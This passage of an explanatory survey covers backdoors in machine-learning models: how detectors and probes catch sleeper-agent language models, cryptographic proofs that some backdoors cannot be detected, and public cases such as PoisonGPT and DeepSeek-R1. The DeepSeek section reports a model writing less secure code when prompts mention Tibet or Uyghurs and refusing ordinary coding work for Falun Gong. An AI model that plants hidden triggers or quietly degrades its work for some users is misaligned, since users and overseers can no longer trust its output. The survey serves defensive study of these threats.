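An attacker can still exploit a natural backdoor, so an alarm about one has some value. A company choosing a model may want to know about the "tomatoes" problem whether or not anyone planned it. But the alarm doesn't show whether someone tampered with the model, and rejecting every model with such a pattern could mean rejecting all 54 in the study.

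### Why most alarms could be false

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, whereas the proportion on a public hub is probably tiny. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on this proportion, b:

share of correct alarms = (d × b) / (d × b + a × (1 − b))

Here d is the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and a is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. For the Lazarus detector, d is 91.4% and a is 9.7%. If half the models have a backdoor, about 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 models have one, as in the earlier example, the detector raises about 91 correct alarms and about 9,690 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct.

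For half the alarms to be correct at that proportion, the detector would have to flag fewer than one clean model in a thousand. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The largest TrojAI test set in the table above had 504 models, about half of them clean.

A second detector could recheck the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 84 backdoored models and 940 clean ones would still be flagged, so 8% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real gain would probably be smaller because, as TrojAI found, different detectors tend to wrongly flag the same clean models. A different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with the original checkpoint, is likely to help more than another detector of the same type.

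### Probes inside language models

In January 2024, Sleeper Agents had shown that safety training could leave a backdoor in place. A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether those models' internal numbers gave the backdoor away, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A linear probe is a very simple classifier that scores a model's internal list of numbers, h, by how far it points in a chosen direction:

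score = h · (average h for one kind of text − average h for the opposite kind)

The researchers found the direction using pairs of generic texts, and didn't need examples of the trigger. One pair consisted of a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes separated prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

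The main caveat is that the researchers' training of these models to misbehave on cue may have made the coming misbehaviour unusually easy to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not know whether the probes would work on a model that became deceptive by itself. This matters less for deliberate backdoors, but how a backdoor is planted can still affect how well the probes work.

In TrojAI's tests, researchers trained probes on 40 language models, using prompts with and without each trigger, and the median ROC-AUC was 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the models had learned to give the target response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. These probes had an easier task than Anthropic's because the researchers knew the triggers and could train on them.

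A probe can also detect a trigger without showing how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into a large set of simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Reese and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on a smaller model and could not isolate any feature for the trigger.

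Like ConfGuard, a probe works only when the trigger is present.

### Recovering triggers from what a model memorised

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a scanner meant to work before anyone uses the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner first makes the model generate text, which may repeat poisoned examples memorised during training. It then searches this text for recurring strings, tests each as a possible trigger, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it generates text.

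*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports tests of a scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed text and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, which is a harder case because the code varies. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in eighteen.

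The scanner depends on the model repeating what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's first step, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. The model generated 512 texts, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner's later steps work from these texts, so it is better suited to triggers with a fixed wording than to topics or styles.

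### Which routes the tests covered

TrojAI's models learned their backdoors from altered training examples, either when trained from scratch or during fine-tuning. The models in the ConfGuard tests and the language-model contests also learned their backdoors in training. These tests therefore cover both routes that involve training, but mostly attackers who poison data. They provide much less evidence about an attacker who controls the whole training run and can penalize the model for being detectable.

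These tests largely leave out backdoors made by editing a model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe such edits but report no detection round devoted to them. Microsoft's scanner would have particular difficulty with a backdoor that someone calculated and wrote into the weights, because the model never saw any poisoned examples to memorise. The best evidence on edited language models still comes from the Lazarus and *TrojanMaxxing* experiments, in which the same people edited the models and tested the detectors.

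TrojAI deliberately left out structural backdoors. Reese and colleagues reason that a buyer can compare a model's architecture with a published design fairly easily. But the comparison requires a trustworthy design and misses backdoors like ImpNet.

TrojAI also did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or the largest language models. Its detectors were never tested on a backdoor like the ones that made coding agents run an attacker's commands. Larger tests could fill some of these gaps, but not all, because theorists have proved that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors under standard assumptions.

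## Mathematical proofs about hidden backdoors

Even if every detector in a test misses a backdoor, a better detector might find it. A proof can rule this out, but only for a precisely defined backdoor and inspector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first definitions and proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier that approves any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the amount requested, and sells this change to applicants. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy, but it is harder to determine whether any practical test could reveal the backdoor.

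### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition starts with an honest training procedure, Train. A dishonest trainer has two other procedures. Backdoor returns a model h and a secret key k. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input on which the model gives the opposite answer:

h(Activate(x, k)) = −h(x)

The answers here are +1 and −1, for example "approve" and "refuse".

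Now imagine a referee who tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor, and hands the resulting model to an inspector. The inspector knows how both procedures work, but not the key or the result of the toss, and has to guess which procedure produced the model. The inspector's advantage measures how much better this goes than guessing:

advantage = | Pr[answers "backdoored" when it is] − Pr[answers "backdoored" when it is not] |

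An inspector's advantage is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power.

The game has a black-box version and a white-box version. In the white-box version, the inspector has both the model's weights and its training data. The inspector could detect the spam filter's one-word backdoor in either version.

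The inspector in the game receives only one model, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who also has the original checkpoint or can repeat the training honestly. The guarantee also applies only as models grow, and doesn't establish how large a real model has to be before the backdoor is safe from discovery.

### A trigger that only its owner can make

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum. It splits an input's numbers into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If all n results match a secret pattern, an added circuit overrides the network's answer. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. With 100 groups, a random input matches about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so testers will almost certainly never find the backdoor by chance. But anyone who reads the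 network can copy the pattern and use it.

A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a private key for signing messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but can't produce one. The backdoored model treats each input as a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a signature σ:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the model gives the answer y
- otherwise it gives the original model's answer

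To find any input on which the two models differ, an inspector would have to forge a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help either, so a bank employee who intercepted a hundred altered applications still could not alter a new one to trigger the backdoor.

This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the proof covers only black-box inspectors. The circuit that checks signatures runs beside the original network, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a white-box inspector can easily discover it. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. They also designed a four-layer version that should look more like a trained network, but could not prove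 that it is undetectable. For an inspector who has the file, the signature-checking circuit is therefore much like a structural backdoor, because the inspector can remove it but can't work out a trigger.

Fine-tuning on clean data usually doesn't change the circuit, for the same reason that clean mails never change the rare word's weight in the spam filter. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network can be made immune to gradient descent by putting three copies of it side by side and letting a final neuron take a majority vote. Changing one weight slightly can affect only one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. This is hardly a practical threat, because a user who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that it learned nothing.

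### Tampering only with the random numbers

To get past a white-box inspector, the backdoor has to leave weights that look exactly like those from honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a method called random Fourier features. Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer computes:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

The numbers in g and b are random and stay fixed during training, which only sets the weights on the neurons' outputs. The model's answer is the sign of the weighted sum.

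The dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and draws each neuron's g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This moves every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign:

φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x)

Suppose g · x + b is 0.1 for some neuron, so its output is cos(36°), or 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the output becomes −0.81. The sign flips in this way in every neuron, so a weighted total of 2.3 becomes about −2.3, whatever weights training produced. The reversal is approximate, so the proof assumes that no input has a total extremely close to zero.

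The trainer uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm, and tampers only with the random number generator. In most directions, the g's look like random draws from a bell curve. Along the secret direction, they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, a distribution theorists call "Gaussian pancakes". An efficient way to tell this distribution from a bell curve without the key would also solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

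Unlike the signature trigger, this one is easy to steal. Anyone who has both the original and the changed version of an input can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input.

The result also means that inspecting a finished model can't prove that the model is robust if its training method allows an undetectable backdoor. Even if the method normally produces models with no adversarial examples, a backdoored model will look the same as a normal one to every efficient inspector, although a small change to any input can flip its answer. Data poisoning probably can't hide a backdoor this well. Goldwasser and colleagues expect it to leave traces that methods like spectral signatures can find.

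In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with two ordinary Python numerical libraries, so an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the weights or answers of clean and backdoored models. This is a useful check on the code but weak evidence of undetectability, because general-purpose tests aren't designed to find layers hidden along an unknown direction. The case for undetectability still depends on the lattice problems being hard, which they did not test.

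### A spike hidden among 10,000 inputs

The second white-box construction uses ReLU neurons, which output g · x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages its neurons' outputs and compares the average with a threshold. In honest training, each weight comes from a bell curve with variance 1. The dishonest trainer adds some variance, θ, along a secret direction ν that involves only a few of the inputs:

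variance along ν = 1 + θ

variance of the weights on input j = 1 + θν_j²

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. The secret direction uses 100 of the inputs equally, so each of its entries is 0.1, and the spike strength θ is 1. The variance doubles from 1 to 2 along the secret direction but rises only to 1.01 on each of the 100 inputs.

An inspector can estimate the variance for one input from its 1,000 weights, one per neuron. The sampling error is √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%, so a 1% rise is too small to distinguish from noise. Looking at pairs of inputs doesn't help much, because the weights on two of the secret inputs have a covariance of 0.01, with a sampling error of about 0.03, and there are some 50 million pairs to check.

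Someone who knows the direction can see the spike at once, because a doubled variance is 22 times the sampling error. But there are roughly 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 inputs from 10,000, so finding the direction by trying every choice is infeasible.

The inspector could instead look for the direction in which the weights vary most, as the spectral signatures method does. But with only 1,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, even a clean network has directions in which the measured variance is about 17 by chance, so a planted variance of 2 doesn't stand out.

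Hiding the backdoor depends on these proportions. If the secret direction used only four inputs, the variance of each would rise by 25%, more than five times the sampling error, and an inspector could find those four by checking inputs one at a time.

Even in the original example, an inspector can do slightly better than guessing by adding up the squares of all 10 million weights. The total should be about 10,000,000 in a clean network and 10,001,000 in a backdoored one, with random variation of about 4,500 either way. If half the networks have backdoors, the inspector will be right about 54% of the time. The proof doesn't exclude such small advantages. Eggen and colleagues note that for this construction the advantage only has to approach zero as the network grows, which is weaker than being negligible in the cryptographic sense.

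### Undetectable but not always useful

The attacker activates the ReLU backdoor by adding a multiple of the secret direction to the input. For ordinary inputs of length 1, the network's average output is about 0.40. Adding three times the secret direction raises it to about 1.74, well above any sensible threshold. But the same addition would raise a clean network's output to 1.26, only because it makes the input larger.

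An outsider who has the weights can raise the output more than the owner can, without needing the key, which the attacker has successfully hidden. Averaging the 1,000 neurons' weights gives a direction that most of the neurons respond to by chance. Adding a step of length 1 in that direction raises the output to about 3.2.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a similar problem with the random Fourier features backdoor. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over an outsider. The 2022 paper never claimed to measure such an advantage. The signature construction avoids this weakness when the original model is robust, because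 nobody without the key can then change the model's answers with small alterations to the input.

### Attempts to cover realistic models

The 2022 white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and few people use such networks today. Later work has tried to extend the proofs to deeper networks, but each attempt involves some compromise.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) give a proof for deep networks and language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and do the same thing. They turn the network into a logic circuit, add a backdoor, scramble the circuit and turn it back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is far too slow for practical use and that, in this proof, even the models without a backdoor have to contain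 scrambled circuits. A company that received such a network would have good reason to question its unusual structure.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) compile cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. No efficient algorithm can find an input that sets off the backdoor, even with access to the weights, so red-teaming and other searches for a trigger fail. According to Eggen and colleagues, though, the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. Like the signature circuit, it hides the trigger better than it hides the backdoor's existence.

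Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, apply the sparse-spike idea to ordinary image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes some of the weights in the network's final, fully connected layers. For each neuron it alters, it turns the original weights w into:

w + noise + ξs

The secret direction s involves only a few of the weights, whereas the random noise is spread over all of them. The random number ξ sets the size of the spike. A trigger pattern in the image produces a signal along the first layer's secret direction. Each layer passes the signal to a secret direction in the next, and the last layer sends it to the target class.

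The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 photographs ranged from 93.5% to 99.6% across three architectures. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the experiments, which is close to guessing.

The proof is meant to cover all other efficient detectors. Trained weights don't follow any known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues had to construct a reference to compare the backdoored model with. They used the original model with the noise but without the spike (w + noise). Telling the two apart is then the sparse-spike problem again. Eggen and colleagues object that this reference is neither the original model nor anything that training would naturally produce, and that the proof relies on ReLU neurons, while many modern networks use other kinds.

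Choudhary and colleagues defend using the noisy model as the reference by arguing that the noise is too small to change any of the model's answers. They conclude that the noisy model is clean and that a detector would be wrong to flag it. This argument rules out a detector that catches the backdoor and never flags a harmless model, but not one that flags added noise. Few honest developers add noise to a finished model, so the operators of a public hub might accept those false alarms. The proof doesn't settle whether an inspector can recognise the noise in real weights.

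The backdoored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. If the noise caused the loss, the reference does not give the same answers as the original. If the spike caused it, an inspector who knew the original's accuracy could use the drop as a test. The theorem concerns very wide layers, and these networks may be too small for it to describe well.

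Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by using a direction the network has already learned. They train a simple classifier to tell two classes apart, such as ships and trucks, from the network's internal numbers near the output. They then amplify the most important parts of the direction that separates the two classes, and search for an image pattern that shifts the internal numbers for ship images along that direction. The altered layer can be merged into the output layer, so the architecture stays the same.

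The backdoored networks assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the chosen class. Much of this success came from the image pattern, which also worked on clean networks. For ships and trucks in one architecture, the pattern worked 33% of the time on the clean network and 93% on the backdoored one. For one pair of tissue types in the other architecture, the rates were 96% and 100%, so the backdoor added almost nothing. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in some networks but fell from 93% to 84% in one.

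There is no proof that this backdoor is undetectable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but say they can't prove, that no practical test can distinguish the amplified direction from one that training strengthened by itself. The 2022 proof doesn't apply because it requires a random secret direction, whereas an inspector can estimate this one from the model. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector has no clean model and can't train one. It is plausible, given how often detectors flag clean models for patterns learned naturally, but so far the backdoor, like other attacks, has only been shown to evade the detectors tried against it.

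### Hidden from an inspector with unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower set of networks. In the other white-box proofs, an inspector with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor. Here the backdoored and clean networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even that inspector could do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart.

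The network has to meet three conditions:

- its first layer is a random table A that compresses n input numbers into m, and training never changes it
- the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels

The trainer first picks a secret pattern z, which is a list of n values that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws the table A so that the products in Az nearly cancel out. Adding the pattern to an input barely changes what the first layer passes on:

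A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The two inputs x and x + z therefore collide, meaning they produce almost the same output. An honestly generated table also has many patterns that nearly cancel, because there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, so one more does not stand out. Finding any of them is hard, but the trainer avoids the search by choosing the pattern before the table.

The inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a fast test comes close to this limit. It is the same crude test as before, which adds up the squares of all the weights. With a backdoor, the total is slightly too small because the trainer has removed nearly all the variation in one direction.

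Their demonstration compresses clothing images from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For those sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little, and they leave a precise estimate to future work. In another experiment, with 100 inputs, the planted pattern cancelled to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern found by three search methods reached only 0.03. But they accept that the statistical guarantee no longer applies when the cancellation is this exact. They think efficient inspectors would still miss the backdoor, but have not proved it.

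A collision makes the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images. This differs from the effects studied in the rest of the field, and it doesn't give the attacker a chosen wrong answer. The second condition also excludes an ordinary ten-class classifier, because the classifier's last layers compress their input. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals the secret pattern to prove that they trained a model.

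### What the proofs assume

Except for Bogdanov and colleagues' statistical result, each proof shows that an efficient detector could be used to efficiently solve a problem that experts believe can't be solved efficiently.

| Backdoor | Assumption | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Any model, black-box inspectors only |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | One hidden layer of random weights |
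| Random ReLU neurons (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The planted clique problem is hard | One hidden layer of random weights |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible | Deep networks that contain scrambled circuits |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | The sparse-spike problem is hard, which follows from planted clique | Image classifiers, compared with a noisy reference |
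| Amplified direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Their own conjecture | Image classifiers, if the inspector has no clean model |
| Collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to stop outsiders finding collisions | Networks that meet the three conditions |

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The shortest step from one point to another is hard to find from a distorted description of the grid. Many of the newest encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on this difficulty, and cryptographers examined it closely while choosing them. The link to random Fourier features has become stronger since 2022. The original argument turned a detector into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and Collins and colleagues describe a later, simpler argument that needs only classical assumptions.

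In the planted clique problem, coin tosses decide which pairs among, say, 10,000 people are friends, and then everyone in a secretly chosen group is made friends with everyone else in it. The task is to detect the group. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. The assumption that no efficient way exists has survived decades of attempts to find one, but no encryption standard depends on it, so fewer people would notice at once if it turned out to be false.

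None of these assumptions had been disproved by late 2026, and papers from that year still rely on them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice and clique problems are hard, and doing so would also settle whether P equals NP. The guarantees therefore depend on the belief that no fast algorithm exists for these problems, and a new algorithm could invalidate one of them. Someone would still have to turn that algorithm into a working detector, because the proofs show only that a detector would yield a fast algorithm, not the reverse.

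### Defences that don't need to find the backdoor

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, a user can still try to prevent them or make them harmless. One way is to verify the training by having the trainer supply a cryptographic proof that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, as Hong and colleagues wanted. This isn't enough against the random-feature backdoors, because the trainer plants them by tampering only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. The proof also has to cover those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give three options: the client supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that they drew them honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

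Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The client must also be able to specify the data and the algorithm, and many clients hire a trainer because they can't. The proof doesn't protect against poisoned data either, since honest training on poisoned examples would produce both a backdoor and a valid proof.

Randomised smoothing works on a finished model. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and σ is the size of the noise on each input number, the smoothed model h̃ satisfies:

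| h̃(x) − h̃(x′) | ≤ (3.84/σ) × distance between x and x′

This holds for any model, no matter how maliciously it was built. If a trigger moves the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 20, the output can change by at most 0.19.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input numbers and L is the fastest rate at which the right answer changes with distance. With 10,000 inputs and a σ of 20, the bound is 4,000 × L, so the guarantee is useful only if the right answer hardly changes over a distance of 4,000. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, and a user can measure it on clean data. Smoothing is also slow. By the paper's bound, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs of the model for every answer.

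The user also has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that error-correcting codes can make the signature trigger survive moderate noise.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see when the right answer f is a linear function, which means that for any r:

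f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get a result for an input x, the user picks a random r, runs the suspect model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. With suitable randomness, both inputs look random and ordinary, so any trigger in x is gone. If the model is right on nearly all ordinary inputs, this will nearly always give the right result for x, and repeating it with different values of r corrects for occasional errors. The method needs no access to the weights and works even against undetectable backdoors.

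The result requires the function the model is meant to learn to have a suitable mathematical structure. The paper covers functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions that can mostly be described by a few large wave-like components. Nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign or refusing a harmful request has such a structure, so it is not yet known whether the result applies to the models in most backdoor experiments.

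*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines more generally when defence is possible. In the paper's game, the attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's answer on the trigger while leaving nearly all other answers unchanged. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender therefore tries to detect the trigger while the model is in use, and doesn't have to judge the model in advance.

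If a class of functions is easy to learn from examples, it is also easy to defend against backdoors. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a copy on its answers, and compares the two on the input being checked. The random inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so if the input being checked is the trigger, the copy gives the answer the function gave before the backdoor was planted, and the two disagree. Christiano and colleagues also found that defence can be easier than learning, for example with small decision trees. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size.

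Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, which makes them more like the models that can't feasibly be defended than like decision trees. Real training may produce only a simpler subset of these programs, and no one has yet proved whether that subset can be defended. The game also assumes a random trigger, so it doesn't cover the signature backdoor, whose owner designs the triggers and can make one from any input.

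## What has been found in public repositories and deployed models

Reports of backdoors in models that people use often mix up three things. Many describe malicious code packed into a model file or the repository around it. Others describe demonstrations, in which researchers plant something harmful to show that it can be done. The third kind, a learned backdoor planted by a real adversary, would be much more serious, but no case appears to have been publicly confirmed as of late 2026.

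Several sources support that figure, though none is based on an exhaustive search. *PoisonGPT* (2025), an article by the security company Barracuda, reports no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. The TrojAI teams, who ran detectors on public models, had found no coordinated attack by January 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou reported for the news site Rest of World in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model.

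Lists of incidents can include cases in which no one used a model backdoor in an attack. Under "real-world incidents", Childress and colleagues include a hijacked software package in test builds of PyTorch, malware in models on Hugging Face, and structural backdoors in a TrojAI test set. The hijack and the malware used ordinary program code. TrojAI built its models only to test detectors, and it excluded structural backdoors.

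### Malicious code and the scanners that look for it

In May 2026, attackers set up a Hugging Face repository that looked like an official OpenAI release and used it to infect Windows computers with software that steals information. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports about 244,000 recorded downloads. HiddenLayer, the security company that investigated the attack, suspects that the attackers inflated this number to make the repository look popular.

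Hubs scan for such code on a large scale. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the Guardian scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

Guardian looks mainly for ways a model file could run code or write to the user's disk when a program loads the file or someone uses the model. It flags any such ability as unsafe, whatever the author's intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a sensible rule for a cautious user, but an honest developer whose model needs unusual custom code can also get a warning, so the 352,000 issues are not a count of attacks.

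The count also depends on the scanner's rules. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. That scan flagged less than 1% of models. The share rose to almost 4% in the later scan, if each flagged model had its own repository. Protect AI had added new checks between the scans, so the rise doesn't show that attacks had become more common.

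Guardian looks for code, so it can't detect a learned backdoor in the weights. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel call learned triggers "nearly invisible" to automated code analysis and human code review.

Structural backdoors are a partial exception, because Guardian also searches the computational graphs of some file formats for suspicious branches. One file it flagged is SoccerTwos.onnx, a model that plays a simple football game. Childress and colleagues call such files suspicious rather than confirmed, noting that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches in them. Elsewhere, their survey seems to attribute all 352,000 issues to structural backdoors, but Protect AI's total covers every kind of issue, with no separate count for structural backdoors.

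### PoisonGPT

The best-known tampered model on a public hub was a demonstration. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how their company, Mithril Security, had altered GPT-J-6B, a public language model from the research group EleutherAI. The company used rank-one editing, the method for changing single facts that BadEdit later adapted, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon while leaving its other knowledge alone.

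Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT, its altered copy of EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the correct name, so the deception relied on users overlooking the missing letter.

The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which Huynh and Hardouin took as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic language, which a false answer about the moon landing should not affect. A quiz on the history of space flight might have exposed the edit. Their broader point still holds, because no benchmark can cover every fact that an attacker might change.

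Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that people downloaded PoisonGPT more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The download page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false answer. Daniel Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and probably hadn't used it in a product.

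Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly announced that the model was malicious. It had not discovered the edit by inspecting the model. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement, since Mithril was selling a way to certify how a model had been trained. But she agreed that the best current methods of examining models can miss important behaviour.

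PoisonGPT is also a borderline case of a backdoor, because its trigger is an ordinary question and any user could get the false answer by accident. The demonstration shows that someone could put a tampered model on a public hub, but it is not evidence that a criminal or a government has done so.

### Political words and insecure code

A deployed model that behaves worse when certain topics come up is harder to interpret. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike ran the public weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

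The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added short phrases to the model's instructions saying who the code was for, such as a hospital, a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, which was irrelevant to the tasks. The model attempted every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, including one without any added phrase. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

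With no added phrase, 19% of the code had security flaws. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change; the absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version led to 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected at the 19% rate.

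CrowdStrike's phrase "up to 50%" suggests that this was the largest of the 120 increases. If so, it probably overstates the typical effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The judge's mistakes could have created a false difference only if they were more common for some phrases than others.

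In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to answer. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

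All of this could happen without a planted trigger. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then affect unrelated work, including code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere.

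The size of the effect fits that explanation. In the Tibet test, about one in ten answers that would otherwise have been secure became vulnerable, whereas backdoors planted by researchers often work more than 90% of the time. The effect also appeared with several related topics, as one would expect from a general association. Neither point is conclusive, because an attacker might prefer a weak backdoor that looks like an accident, and a trigger can be a whole topic. Testing an earlier checkpoint could help show when in training the effect arose, but not whether anyone intended it.

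FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, goes further than CrowdStrike by raising the possibility of intent in its title. CrowdStrike's measurements can't support that suggestion, because an unintended effect of training would produce the same numbers.

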